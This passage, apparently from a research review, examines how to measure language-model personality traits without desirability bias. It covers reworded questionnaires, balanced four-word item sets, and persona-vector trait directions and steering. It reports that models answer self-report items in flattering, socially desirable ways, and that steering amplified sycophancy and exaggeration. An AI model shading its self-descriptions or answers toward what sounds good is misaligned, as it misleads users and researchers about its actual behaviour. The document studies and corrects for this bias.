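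The loss could be severe for comparisons between models. On four of the Big Five traits, the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested differed almost entirely in a level shared across those traits. Matched pairs would discard nearly all of that difference, whether it came from flattery or from better behaviour. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo may likewise have come to resemble the other models either because the rankings removed a bias or because they removed a real difference in level.

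Using different statements could reduce the problem. Bäckström and Björklund's neutral items include "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which indicates conscientiousness, and "Feel at ease even with being alone", which indicates low extraversion. If judges found the two equally desirable, a wish to look good would favour neither. A real rise in both traits would make the first statement more accurate and the second less so, so respondents would be more likely to choose the first. Researchers would need many such pairs across all five traits.

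## Rewritten and balanced items for language models

Forced choice changes how a respondent answers, but not the statements themselves. Researchers can also change the statements, as Bäckström and Björklund did when they reworded items neutrally for people. Two groups have tried rewording items for language models. Their experiments help show what comparing models' traits at equal desirability would need, though neither group set out to make that comparison.

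### Hiding the trait

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what the items measure. "Has a forgiving nature" comes close to naming agreeableness, so a model could recognise the trait and answer every item about it in the same way, however it behaves in ordinary conversations. They rewrote all 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, to describe concrete behaviour without using trait words. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Each new statement was scored for the same trait and in the same direction as the original. They did the same with a 40-item questionnaire about values, such as security and achievement, and gave the old and new versions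 to eight openly available models.

Rewriting the statements made the traits harder to recognise but did not hide them completely. A program that compares the meanings of texts matched 77 per cent of the original Big Five statements to the right trait, and 48 per cent of the rewritten ones. The models' average score for identifying the trait fell from .85 to .68, where 1 is perfect.

Song and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on which trait an item belonged to. The share would be 100 per cent if a model gave one score to every agreeableness item, another to every extraversion item, and so on. The average share fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models. Random grouping of the items would explain about 9 per cent, so a little over a third of the consistency beyond chance remained. On the values questionnaire, the share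 fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, and it did not fall in three of the eight models.

The new statements may also suit a chatbot less well. "Tends to be lazy" could describe a chatbot that skips part of a task, but "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear" could not. Arbitrary answers to irrelevant statements would also make a model look less consistent. The researchers also ranked the five traits by the probabilities that each model assigned to prepared replies to real users' questions. The average correlation between this ranking and the questionnaire ranking rose from .26 to .46 with the new statements. Arbitrary answers should have lowered it, which suggests that they aren't the whole explanation. But each model's correlation is imprecise because it is based on only five traits.

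### The better answer is still visible

The rewritten forgiveness item is "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly". It no longer names the trait, but it still sounds good, so a model biased toward good-sounding answers can agree with it without inferring that it measures agreeableness. Likewise, "sometimes cuts the waiter off mid-sentence with a sharp remark" is as clearly a criticism as the original rudeness item. In the formula rating = t + b × d, hiding the trait does not bring d closer to zero.

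Some rewrites probably changed an item's desirability by accident. "Tends to be quiet" became "can share a long car ride without feeling any need to fill the silence", which is closer to a compliment. Song and colleagues checked how recognisable the traits were but did not measure how desirable either version sounded.

Their measure of consistency cannot separate the two either. Suppose a model gives 5 to every good-sounding statement and 1 to every bad-sounding one. After reverse-scoring, it scores 5 on every item for four traits and 1 on every neuroticism item. Differences between traits then explain 100 per cent of the variation, although the model has distinguished only good from bad. The fall from 49 to 24 per cent could mean that the models recognised fewer traits, or that the better answer became less obvious in some items. Because the researchers published every old and new statement,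 judges could rate the desirability of both versions and see where it changed.

The experiment also compared four base models with their post-trained versions. On the original values questionnaire, trait-like grouping by value explained 42 per cent of the variation in the base models and 61 per cent in the post-trained versions. On the rewritten questionnaire, it explained 45 per cent in both. Post-training may therefore make answers more consistent mainly when an item's topic is obvious. Four pairs of models are too few to establish this, and the Big Five items showed no consistent pattern.

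### Neutral questions in the third person

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to reduce desirability bias directly. Silicon sampling uses a language model to simulate how a human population would answer a survey. The researchers gave three models characteristics such as age, race and party for 5,441 invented Americans, had the models answer ten questions from a national election survey as those people, and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

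The original questions addressed the respondent as "you", while the reworded ones asked what "this respondent" would think. Four questions had further changes, such as less evaluative language or new answer labels.

Nine of the ten questions had an answer that the researchers classed as socially desirable. For these, they calculated a desirability gap, which is how much further the simulated answers leaned towards the desirable end than the real ones did, as a fraction of the scale. On a question with one desirable answer, a gap of .20 means that 20 percentage points more of the simulated people chose it. With the original wording, all three models leaned towards desirable answers on average. The table gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction:

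| Model | Original wording | Third person only | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .314 | .250 | .249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .198 | .155 | .148 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .178 | .207 | .221 |

The full rewording removed about a fifth of the gap for the smaller Llama model and a quarter for GPT-4.1 mini, but it widened the gap for the larger Llama model. Only the smaller Llama model improved consistently enough across the nine questions to suggest that the improvement would extend to other questions. The third-person wording alone worked almost as well, and its improvement was reliable for both the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1 mini.

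A less desirable answer is not always more accurate. With the original wording, the larger Llama model's simulated people chose "favor" on same-sex marriage 17 percentage points less often than real respondents did. Rewording moved even more of them towards "oppose".

These results are hard to apply to a model's own traits, because the models were predicting people's answers. If a researcher asked how "this assistant" would act, a model might describe assistants in general. Two models could then get the same score because they had learned the same things about assistants, even if they behaved differently.

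In a preamble, Chapala and colleagues also asked for sincerity and told the model that there were no correct or desirable answers. This increased GPT-4.1 mini's average gap by .065, so asking a model to be honest is a poor substitute for balancing the items.

### Building a four-term set for an assistant

A limited search found no studies that gave language models complete four-term sets, though some may exist. *LMLPA* (2024) presents a personality assessment for language models whose word list contains all the words of two of Peabody's sets, but arranged as ordinary pairs of a compliment and a criticism. It lists "cautious" against "rash" under conscientiousness and "bold" against "timid" under extraversion. It also lists "thrifty" against "extravagant" and "generous" against "stingy" under two different traits. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*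 (2024) analyses the probabilities that models assign to 100 trait adjectives, but it too arranges the words by Big Five trait.

The procedure below is a proposal, and the ratings in its example are invented. Suppose a developer wants to know how readily different assistants commit to an answer when the answer is uncertain. The item could be "When a question has no certain answer, I am ...", completed with "careful", "over-hesitant", "decisive" or "reckless". Each assistant rates all four versions from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

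Naming the situation in an item helps because compliments tend to be broader than criticisms. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 876 German words for describing people and found that the more favourable words were more abstract. If the item doesn't name a situation, a model might accept "careful" because it checks its arithmetic and reject "over-hesitant" because it gives medical advice freely, so the two answers would describe different behaviour.

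The developer should draft several candidates for each of the four positions, since many will be unsuitable. One group of judges then rates how desirable it would be for an assistant to fit each word, from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. Another group estimates how many times out of 100 uncertain questions an assistant that fits the word would hold back from a definite answer. Using different judges makes opinions about one property less likely to influence ratings of the other.

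| Word | Desirability | Times it would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 7.6 | 70 |
| over-hesitant | 2.8 | 90 |
| hesitant | 3.4 | 74 |
| decisive | 6.8 | 30 |
| reckless | 1.6 | 10 |
| hasty | 4.2 | 26 |

The developer can check a set by putting its words' desirability ratings into the formulas for D and E. For "careful", "over-hesitant", "decisive" and "reckless", D is 0.5 and E is 2.5. A model that only favoured good-sounding words would get a D one fifth the size of its E, and would wrongly appear restrained. Replacing "over-hesitant" with "hesitant" and "reckless" with "hasty" makes D = (7.6 + 3.4 − 6.8 − 4.2) / 4 = 0.

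The replacements are also closer to the compliments in how much of the behaviour they imply. "Careful" and "hesitant" imply holding back 70 and 74 times, whereas "over-hesitant" implied 90. A moderate model is therefore less likely to get a high E just because the criticisms describe more extreme behaviour. Judges should also say what sort of restraint each word suggests, because "hesitant" could mean slow to answer rather than unwilling to commit.

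Judges may not be able to agree on how well an item suits a language model. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three psychology interns rated 300 questionnaire items on several properties. Their agreement was .73 for desirability but only .10 for how much an item depended on human circumstances, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Writing items about an assistant's ordinary tasks would be safer than asking judges to pick suitable ones from a human questionnaire.

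Each word should go to the model in a fresh conversation. Otherwise, a model that has just accepted "decisive" might reject "hesitant" to stay consistent. GPT-4's scores also became more flattering when it saw more questions at once. However, when it saw only one question at a time, its answers were near the midpoint and may have been noncommittal. The developer could repeat part of the test with several words together to see whether the models still rank in the same order on D. Reversing the rating scale in half of the conversations would help cancel any preference for one end of it.

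Finally, the developer should repeat the test with paraphrases, such as "slow to commit to an answer" for "hesitant". Chapala and colleagues used only one wording for each version of a question so, as they acknowledge, they cannot separate the effect of the third person from the effect of their phrasing. New paraphrases need their own ratings, because a small change in wording can upset the balance. With 14 sets, 5 paraphrases of each word and 10 conversations for each paraphrase, one trait requires 2,800 answers from each model. Software can collect these, so rating the words would probably take more human effort than testing the models.

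### Do differences between models survive?

A difference in D between two models means little unless it is larger than the variation in each model's own score. Repeating the same question shows how much the score varies by chance. But an unusual response to one word can shift the score the same way on every run, so the comparison must also include variation between paraphrases and between sets.

Suppose the average D scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.30, and each average has a standard error of 0.10. Subtracting the error variance leaves a true standard deviation of √(0.30² − 0.10²), or about 0.28, so nearly all of the spread reflects differences between models. If the standard error were 0.28, the true standard deviation would be only about 0.11. A simple way to check whether the differences are reliable is to divide the sets into halves and see whether the models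 fall in a similar order in each.

Reliable differences on one trait would not show that the models have several distinct traits. To test for several traits, the developer needs D scores for others, such as how much an assistant discloses or how strictly it follows instructions. The developer can then compare the correlations among D scores with the correlations among ordinary scores. Both kinds of score can come from the same answers, since the rating for "careful" minus the rating for "hasty" is an ordinary score running from bad to good.

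If the ordinary scores on different traits correlate but the D scores do not, evaluation probably linked the ordinary scores. In the earlier calculation of how evaluation merges traits, a shared E made the ordinary scores correlate at .80, while the D scores would have correlated at zero. Because neither end of D is better than the other, the sign of a correlation between two D scores depends on which way of acting is scored as positive. The researcher should therefore compare the sizes of the correlations and ignore their signs.

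Noise could produce the same pattern, because unreliable scores correlate weakly with any other measure. If two sets of D scores correlate at .20 and each has a reliability of .25, the estimated correlation without noise is .20 / .25, or .80. The traits would then be no more distinct than the ordinary scores suggested. With reliabilities of .80, the estimate would be .25, and the traits would be largely separate.

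| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| D differs reliably between models, and D scores on different traits are nearly unrelated | Evidence for distinct traits at equal desirability |
| D differs reliably, but D scores on different traits are strongly related | Models differ in one general way of acting, such as restraint |
| D hardly differs despite small errors, while E differs a lot | Evidence against distinct traits; the ordinary differences were mostly evaluative |
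| The errors in D are as large as the differences | The test is too imprecise to decide |

The number of models also limits what the test can show. With 25 models, two unrelated traits could easily have a correlation between −.4 and .4. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 25 models may provide less evidence than 25 independent cases. The test developer should also confirm that any low correlations hold within families of similar models, as well as across the whole group.

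### Whose idea of desirable?

The invented desirability ratings above were for an assistant, and ratings for a person might differ. If judges thinking of an adult gave "decisive" 8.4 instead of 6.8, the balanced set's D value would be −0.4. A model that favoured whatever people admire in an adult would then appear more willing to commit than it is.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada and colleagues use desirability ratings for an adult person. They explain that they wanted a standard definition of desirability from human research rather than the preferences of one AI company or a consensus among models. This makes results easier to compare with human studies. Ratings for an assistant would be more relevant to how developers train chatbots and what users want from them, but no established set of such norms exists.

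Raters also disagree about what is desirable. Chapala and colleagues had five annotators independently label the most desirable answer to each question. All five agreed on 7 of 10 American questions and 4 of 10 questions from a survey used in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. Discussion settled most of the others. On every question with an agreed desirable answer, left-leaning respondents were closer to that answer than right-leaning ones, often by a wide margin. A researcher who removes "desirability" from responses to these questions may therefore also remove political opinion.

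Averaging ratings of trait items from two countries could make "decisive" look neutral when it is praise in one and criticism in the other. Researchers should report the spread of the ratings along with the average, and check whether each set of items is balanced within each population.

Models could do some of the rating. In the study by Leistner and colleagues, about 15 people rated the desirability of each German word from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated .95 with their averages. The researchers consider GPT-4o a workable substitute for human raters of desirability, at least for the Western, educated populations that psychologists usually study. But its ratings were more extreme than people's, and adjusting for this still leaves a typical error of about 9 points per word.

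In a four-term set, independent errors of that size would shift the D value by about 4 points. If the compliments are 50 points more desirable than the criticisms, the E value is 25. Rating errors alone could therefore raise or lower a model's D by about a sixth of its E. Over 14 sets, these errors would mostly average out unless the rating model consistently overrated one way of acting.

The .95 may also be too high an estimate for newly written items. Hommel, one of the researchers, had trained a smaller model to predict desirability, and it reached .92 on words from its training but only .65 on new ones. Leistner and colleagues could not tell which words were in GPT-4o's training data, and assumed that all of them were.

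GPT-4o was worse at rating other properties. Its estimates of how many people each word applies to correlated .78 with people's estimates, but also correlated .71 with people's ratings of desirability, after correction for unreliability. People's ratings of these two properties correlated only .54. A model asked how much restraint a word implies might likewise be influenced by how good the word sounds. It would make sense to use models to screen a long list for desirability, and people to rate the final candidates and judge what behaviour each one describes.

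A third option is to use desirability ratings from the model under test. If a model's answers follow its own idea of what is desirable, these ratings should predict the distortion best. But adjusting for them can also remove a real difference between models. A restrained assistant may rate restraint as more desirable than other assistants do, because the same training produced both its conduct and its rating. Adjusting its D for that rating would then make it look less restrained than it is.

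Some evidence suggests that human norms miss part of what drives models' answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* identifies a main dimension along which models differ across many questionnaires. Models' positions on this dimension correlated at .91 in absolute value with their scores on a human scale of desirable responding. Across 289 items, though, the interns' desirability ratings correlated at only .39 in absolute value with how strongly and in which direction each item was related to the dimension, so they accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation between items. The models may follow a different idea of what is desirable, or the dimension may mostly reflect something else, such as willingness to claim an inner life.

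Researchers can reasonably choose one norm in advance, preferably people's ratings for an assistant doing the same task, and then recalculate D under the other norms. If one model scores as more restrained than another under every norm, the choice of judges did not create the difference. If the order changes, the researchers should report which norm produced which order, since the models' ratings alone cannot show which norm is right.

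## Contrastive prompts and directions inside the model

Every method described so far relies on a model's answers to questions about a trait. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can instead look for the trait in its activations, the numbers its network computes. The contrastive prompts they use to find it can still mix description with evaluation.

### Making a trait direction

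A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model that uses 3,584 numbers for each token at each layer.

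Chen and colleagues introduced an influential way of finding trait directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, describe the steps. For a trait such as "impolite", they have five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep those that score at least 50 both for expressing the trait and for coherence. They average the activations at one layer over all the tokens in an answer, and then over all the answers of the same kind. The last step is a subtraction:

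trait direction = average activations under the trait instructions − average activations under the opposite instructions

Features that the two groups of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, mostly cancel out. The direction retains any consistent difference between the groups, including differences the researchers didn't intend.

Researchers can use the direction in two ways. To measure a trait, they calculate how far a new answer lies along the direction, which is its projection. To change a trait, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering:

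projection = (a · v) / |v|

steered activations = a + α × v

Here a is the list of activations, v is the trait direction, |v| is its length and α sets the steering strength. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

### Two differences in one direction

The usual way of writing instructions is likely to produce pairs such as "cautious" and "rash", which differ in favourability as well as restraint. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had a model write instructions for 240 traits, and they publish the prompt in *The Assistant Axis*. In it, they ask for one instruction that commands the trait and one that commands the opposing behaviour, and their example pairs "impolite or harsh" with "polite and respectful".

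Other pairs contrast two qualities that could both be compliments. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample pair for "consistent" in which one instruction asks for established methods and the other for innovative ones.

An invented example with three numbers instead of 3,584 shows what a lopsided pair does. Suppose the first number represents restraint, the second represents evaluation and the third represents how much the assistant discloses. The direction from "rash" to "cautious" is (2, 4, 0), and the direction from "secretive" to "frank" is (0, 4, 2). Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite:

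cosine = (2 × 0 + 4 × 4 + 0 × 2) / (√20 × √20) = 16 / 20 = .80

The overlap between the caution and frankness directions comes entirely from the middle number, which represents evaluation. Without it, the directions are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are perpendicular. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that caution and frankness are nearly the same thing inside this model. Evaluation can also make separate traits merge on a questionnaire.

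Individual measurements can also be wrong. An answer at (0, 2, 0), which is pleasant but no more restrained than average, has a projection of 1.8 on the cautious–rash direction, while an answer at (1, 0, 0), which is restrained but not pleasant, has a projection of only 0.4.

In a real network, no single number stands for evaluation, so the researcher can't just delete the middle one.

### The balanced version

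A four-term set gets around this. The design below is a proposal that applies Peabody's idea to activations. The model answers the same questions under four instructions, one for each word, and the researcher averages the activations for each. In the example, the averages could be:

| Instruction | Restraint | Evaluation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Timid | 1 | −2 | 0 |
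| Bold | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rash | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each word now stands for its own list of averages, and the researcher calculates two directions:

description direction = [(cautious − bold) + (timid − rash)] / 2

evaluation direction = [(cautious − timid) + (bold − rash)] / 2

These two directions work like the description and evaluation scores for ratings. The first is (2, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 4, 0). Their sum is (2, 4, 0), the usual direction from "rash" to "cautious". The sum gives that direction for any four lists of numbers, because "timid" and "bold" cancel out when the two formulas are added.

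The same calculation for "frank", "indiscreet", "discreet" and "secretive" would give a description direction of (0, 0, 2). The cosine between caution and frankness then falls from .80 to zero. The researcher doesn't need to know where the network represents evaluation to do any of this.

### Do the two contrasts agree?

The description direction is the average of two contrasts, cautious − bold and timid − rash. Averaging them makes sense only if they point in roughly the same direction, which their cosine similarity measures. They would diverge if "timid" led the model to write shy answers and "cautious" led it to write careful ones.

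A cosine of 1 is unlikely, since each average comes from a limited number of answers. Geng and colleagues built several directions for the same trait by having the model play different pairs of fictional characters. Directions for the same trait had a median similarity of .60, compared with about zero for different traits. Each direction came from at most 30 answers per side, so directions built from larger samples might be more similar. Splitting the answers for a single contrast into random halves and comparing the two resulting directions would show how high the cosine could be for a given sample size.

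The two contrasts can also agree even though both contain some evaluation. Suppose the set is unbalanced, with evaluation numbers of 2 for "cautious", 1 for "bold", −1 for "timid" and −2 for "rash". Both contrasts are then (2, 1, 0), so their cosine is 1.

The cosine between the description and evaluation directions is .45 here instead of zero, which would hint at the problem. But the model itself may associate restraint with being good, perhaps because its post-training rewarded careful answers. To tell these explanations apart, judges could rate how desirable the model's answers are under each instruction. If the cautious answers sound better than the bold ones, the materials are out of balance. If they sound equally good and the two directions still overlap, the association is more likely to be in the model.

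### A steering test

Steering can show whether the directions affect behaviour, while cosines describe where they point. If the description direction is sound, adding it should make the model's answers more cautious and timid and less bold and rash, and judges should find them about as desirable as before. Adding the evaluation direction should make the answers more cautious and bold and less timid and rash, without much changing how restrained they are.

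*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) offers a template for measuring such effects. Its experiment steers a model along trait directions while the model plays simple economic games. It then measures a judge model's ratings of the answers, the projection of the activations on the direction, and the model's actual choices, such as how many dollars it gives away. The projection is the weakest evidence of the three, because adding a direction at a layer automatically raises the projection at that layer. In a test of caution, the choice could be whether the model asks before it deletes a file.

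Steering can also reveal an unwanted evaluative component in a trait direction. Wu and Henriksson steered three models along seven trait directions and had them grade short school answers. Steering towards "evil" or "impolite" made the grading harsher, while steering towards "good" or "optimistic" made it more lenient. The effects were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in two of the models, but steering the third away from "evil" raised its grades by 0.23. The instructions used to derive the "evil" direction were about harming people, so a change in grading suggests that the direction contains something more general.

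That general component isn't simply favourability. Steering the same model towards "factual", which is also a compliment, lowered its grades by 0.10. A kind teacher may well grade more leniently than a cruel one, so some of the effect may come from the trait's descriptive content. Steering in either direction also often made the models' own answers worse, so a steering test needs to check their quality too.

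Desirable traits bring a further difficulty, because models already show so much of them. Feng and colleagues steered a model along ten Big Five directions and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100. Five of the results are:

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
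| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering could easily make the model careless, but could not make it noticeably more dependable or calm because the model already scored near the top of the scale on those traits. Steering hardly raised self-interest, and the researchers attribute this to safety training.

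Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found a similar pattern for 53 traits in two other models. A psychologist who did not know the models' results judged seven of 17 traits desirable in a clinician. Six of the traits were strong in both models without steering, and all six were among those seven. Steering produced the largest gains on traits such as exaggeration and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

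In a test of the description direction, "cautious" may already be near its ceiling, so a failure to rise further would be weak evidence against the direction. The test would be more informative if it also steered towards boldness and gave more weight to "timid" and "rash".

### When a model plays some words weakly

The balanced version also assumes that the model can play all four parts equally well. Results from Geng and colleagues make this doubtful when an instruction names only the trait. They required at least ten strong answers for each end of a trait scale. On 54 scales, one end was clearly harmful, and on 18 of these the model produced too few strong answers for that end. They attribute this to post-training.

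Suppose the model plays "rash" only half as strongly as it should, so that the average for "rash" is (−0.5, −1, 0) instead of (−1, −2, 0). The contrast timid − rash becomes (1.5, −1, 0), while cautious − bold is still (2, 0, 0). The description direction is then (1.75, −0.5, 0), which leans towards the less desirable answers. A pleasant but unremarkable assistant would therefore look bolder than it is.

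If the model played "timid" and "rash" at half strength, the description direction would be (1.5, 0, 0), which is shorter but still free of evaluation. Evaluation enters the direction when the model suppresses one of these words more than the other. To prevent this, a researcher could have judges score how strongly each answer expresses its word, then select answers so that the four groups match in strength.

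Geng and colleagues solved their own problem by naming both a fictional character and a trait in every instruction. For example, they told the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, instead of only telling it to be cunning. None of the 54 scales then lost its harmful end. But a character has many other traits. If the bold characters were mostly heroes and the rash ones mostly teenagers, the contrast between them would include heroism and age. Using several varied characters for each word would reduce this effect.

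### The largest components of trait space

Researchers have not yet reported balanced directions for large sets of traits, but two studies have examined how hundreds of ordinary trait directions relate to one another. Both used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular line along which it varies most, and so on. If most trait directions partly encode evaluation, it should appear in the first few components.

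Lu and colleagues analysed 240 trait directions in each of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma and Qwen needed only four components to account for 70 per cent of the variation, and Llama needed seven. The first component runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, and its make-up was similar in all three models, with correlations above .81. These are some of the traits closest to each end:

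| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, goofy |
| Qwen | calm, solemn, serious, methodical | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent |
| Llama | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, earnest | flippant, impulsive, petty, bitter |

Geng and colleagues studied a single model but could compare it with people. They used trait scales such as "warm–cold" from a website where about 3.4 million people had contributed 77 million ratings of fictional characters. For each scale, they wrote ten situations in which people at opposite ends would act differently, and had the model respond as characters from each end. They ended up with directions for 385 scales.

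The first component accounts for 37 per cent of the variation between these directions and separates competence scales, such as "knowledgeable–ignorant" and "diligent–lazy". The second accounts for 22 per cent and separates warmth scales, such as "friendly–unfriendly" and "cruel–kind".

To compare the model with people, the researchers calculated how similar each pair of scales was in the model's activations and how strongly the pair correlated in human ratings. Across 73,920 pairs, the two measures correlated at .77. The correlation was still .71 after they removed pairs of near-synonyms, which any model that knew the words' meanings could match.

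The method may have raised this figure somewhat, because the model played the characters whom people had rated highest and lowest on each scale. If people see the same characters as both cruel and arrogant, those characters help define both directions and make them more alike. On the 220 scales where the comparison was possible, the correlation was .78 with characters and a still substantial .64 when the model got only the trait words.

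### Evaluation, co-occurrence or the assistant role?

These components could reflect only evaluation. Most traits at one end of each component are flattering, and the pattern in Qwen 2.5-7B resembles one that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 in people's judgements of trait words. They identified two dimensions from good to bad, one social and the other intellectual.

The components could also reflect traits that occur together in people. Diligent people may tend to be more knowledgeable because they study more, and a model trained on descriptions of people would learn the association. The match with human ratings supports this explanation and the evaluative one equally well. Someone who admires Hermione Granger may rate her as more knowledgeable, kinder and braver than her behaviour warrants, and such generous ratings would contribute to the correlations in the human data.

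Lu and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the first component measures how much an answer resembles the model's ordinary assistant character. Their main evidence comes from a separate analysis of 275 roles. Its first component runs from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and sea monsters at the other. The models' ordinary answers are almost at one end of this component, but far from the ends of the others. Evaluation explains the role component poorly, since being a bard is no worse than being a consultant.

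Evaluation alone does not explain the first component in Gemma and Qwen, since "whimsical" and "goofy" are hardly criticisms and "solemn" is hardly a compliment. It looks rather like Peabody's tight–loose dimension. Llama's version, which runs from "diplomatic" and "supportive" to "petty" and "bitter", looks much more like a scale from good to bad. If so, removing the first component would remove different content from different models and could distort a comparison between them.

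One result suggests that the assistant role partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the role analysis on the base version of Gemma and found nearly the same components. They ran the base model on answers written by the post-trained model, so the text already had the assistant's style. Still, the base model's activations separated the answers in much the same way, which suggests that it had learned most of the distinction from ordinary text.

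Researchers could test the three explanations against each other by having people rate all 240 traits on how desirable they are, how much self-control they imply and how typical they are of an assistant. The most informative traits would be those for which the ratings disagree, such as "witty", which is desirable but not very typical of an assistant, and "long-winded", which is typical but undesirable. For now, the most reasonable view is that the first component mixes all three, in proportions that vary between models.

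### Are trait directions independent?

Feng and colleagues describe Big Five traits as "approximately orthogonal" directions, meaning nearly perpendicular. That seems to leave little room for a shared evaluative component. Their own figures are less tidy:

| Pair of traits | Cosine | Sign that evaluation alone would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | .75 | + |
| Calm and careless | −.71 | − |
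| Nervous and careless | .60 | + |
| Outgoing and careless | .64 | − |

The first three cosines are what we would expect if good and bad traits had opposite directions. The last is not, because "outgoing" is usually a compliment. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a stereotype of outgoing people as impulsive. That stereotype is an association between descriptions, so these cosines are further evidence that the directions share more than evaluation.

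An average cosine can make directions look more independent than they are, because positive and negative values cancel out. In Geng and colleagues' data, the average cosine between the directions for different scales was .003. Their index of how many dimensions the directions effectively occupy was 5.16. If the directions are about equally long, this implies a typical cosine of about .44, ignoring the sign, compared with about .02 for random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

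Steering provides the stronger evidence for independence. Feng and colleagues held steering towards "outgoing" constant and varied steering towards "compassionate" from −1 to 2. The judge's scores for agreeableness rose by 13 points, while those for extraversion rose by only 2. When they steered towards "nervous" at a strength of 2, nervousness rose by 84 points and carelessness by 15.

That 15 is surprisingly small. The cosine between the two directions is .60, so if they are about equally long, steering towards "nervous" at a strength of 2 also moves the activations 1.2 units along the "careless" direction. Steering 1 unit towards "careless" raised carelessness by 81 points. Most of what the two directions share is therefore probably something other than the behaviour the judge rated as careless, such as unfavourability or a departure from the assistant's usual manner. Alternatively, nervousness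 may make a model more watchful, which would offset some of the carelessness.

Other studies differ on how much trait directions overlap and which directions work for steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that several Big Five directions were nearly perpendicular, and that the directions along which activations varied most were useless for steering. Lu and colleagues, however, changed how readily models took on other characters by steering along a direction close to their first principal component. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found considerable overlap between some traits, including agreeableness and openness. These studies used different models, instructions and ways of calculating directions, so the degree of overlap may depend on the procedure as much as on the traits.

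### Subtracting goodness

A researcher who suspects that a trait direction contains evaluation might try to remove it directly. The simplest way is to make a "goodness" direction g, for example by contrasting instructions to be good and bad, and subtract the part of the trait direction that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · g / |g|²) × g

Unlike balancing, this doesn't need a set of four words, so it would work for "honest" or "cruel" and could be applied to hundreds of existing directions. Its weakness is that the result depends entirely on g.

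Subtraction removes too little evaluation if evaluation occupies more than one direction, as Geng and colleagues' two components suggest it may. Suppose the three numbers now stand for restraint, social goodness and intellectual goodness, and the direction from "rash" to "cautious" is (2, 1, 3). If the researcher makes g from "kind" and "cruel", g might be (0, 1, 0). The subtraction then leaves (2, 0, 3), in which intellectual goodness is still larger than restraint.

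The subtraction removes too much if g contains some of the trait. In the original example, where the cautious–rash direction is (2, 4, 0), a researcher might make g from traits such as "patient", "calm" and "careful". Since these imply restraint as well as goodness, g might be (1, 4, 0). Subtracting it leaves about (0.9, −0.2, 0), so more than half the restraint is gone. Using the first principal component as g carries the same risk, for the reason Saucier and colleagues gave about treating the largest factor in human ratings as evaluation.

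*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that removing all overlap between the Big Five directions, by forcing them to be perpendicular, made steering much less effective, so the study separated only pairs with a cosine above .5. The paper's explanation is that traits share structure the model needs to respond sensibly. Subtraction also shortens a direction, which weakens steering at a given strength, so a fair comparison would restore the original lengths.

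When Geng and colleagues removed their first component from all 385 directions, the correlation with human impressions fell from .77 to .61. A good deal of structure survived, but it isn't necessarily descriptive, because the second component, warmth, remained and is at least as evaluative as the first.

Balancing can handle several kinds of evaluation at once, but only if the words match on each. "Cautious" and "bold" might be equally desirable overall, while "cautious" sounds more competent and "bold" more likeable. Judges would then need to rate social and intellectual desirability separately. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* also distinguishes how pleasant a characteristic is to have from how favourably it portrays someone, which may matter here. Distress, for example, is unpleasant but doesn't necessarily make someone look bad.

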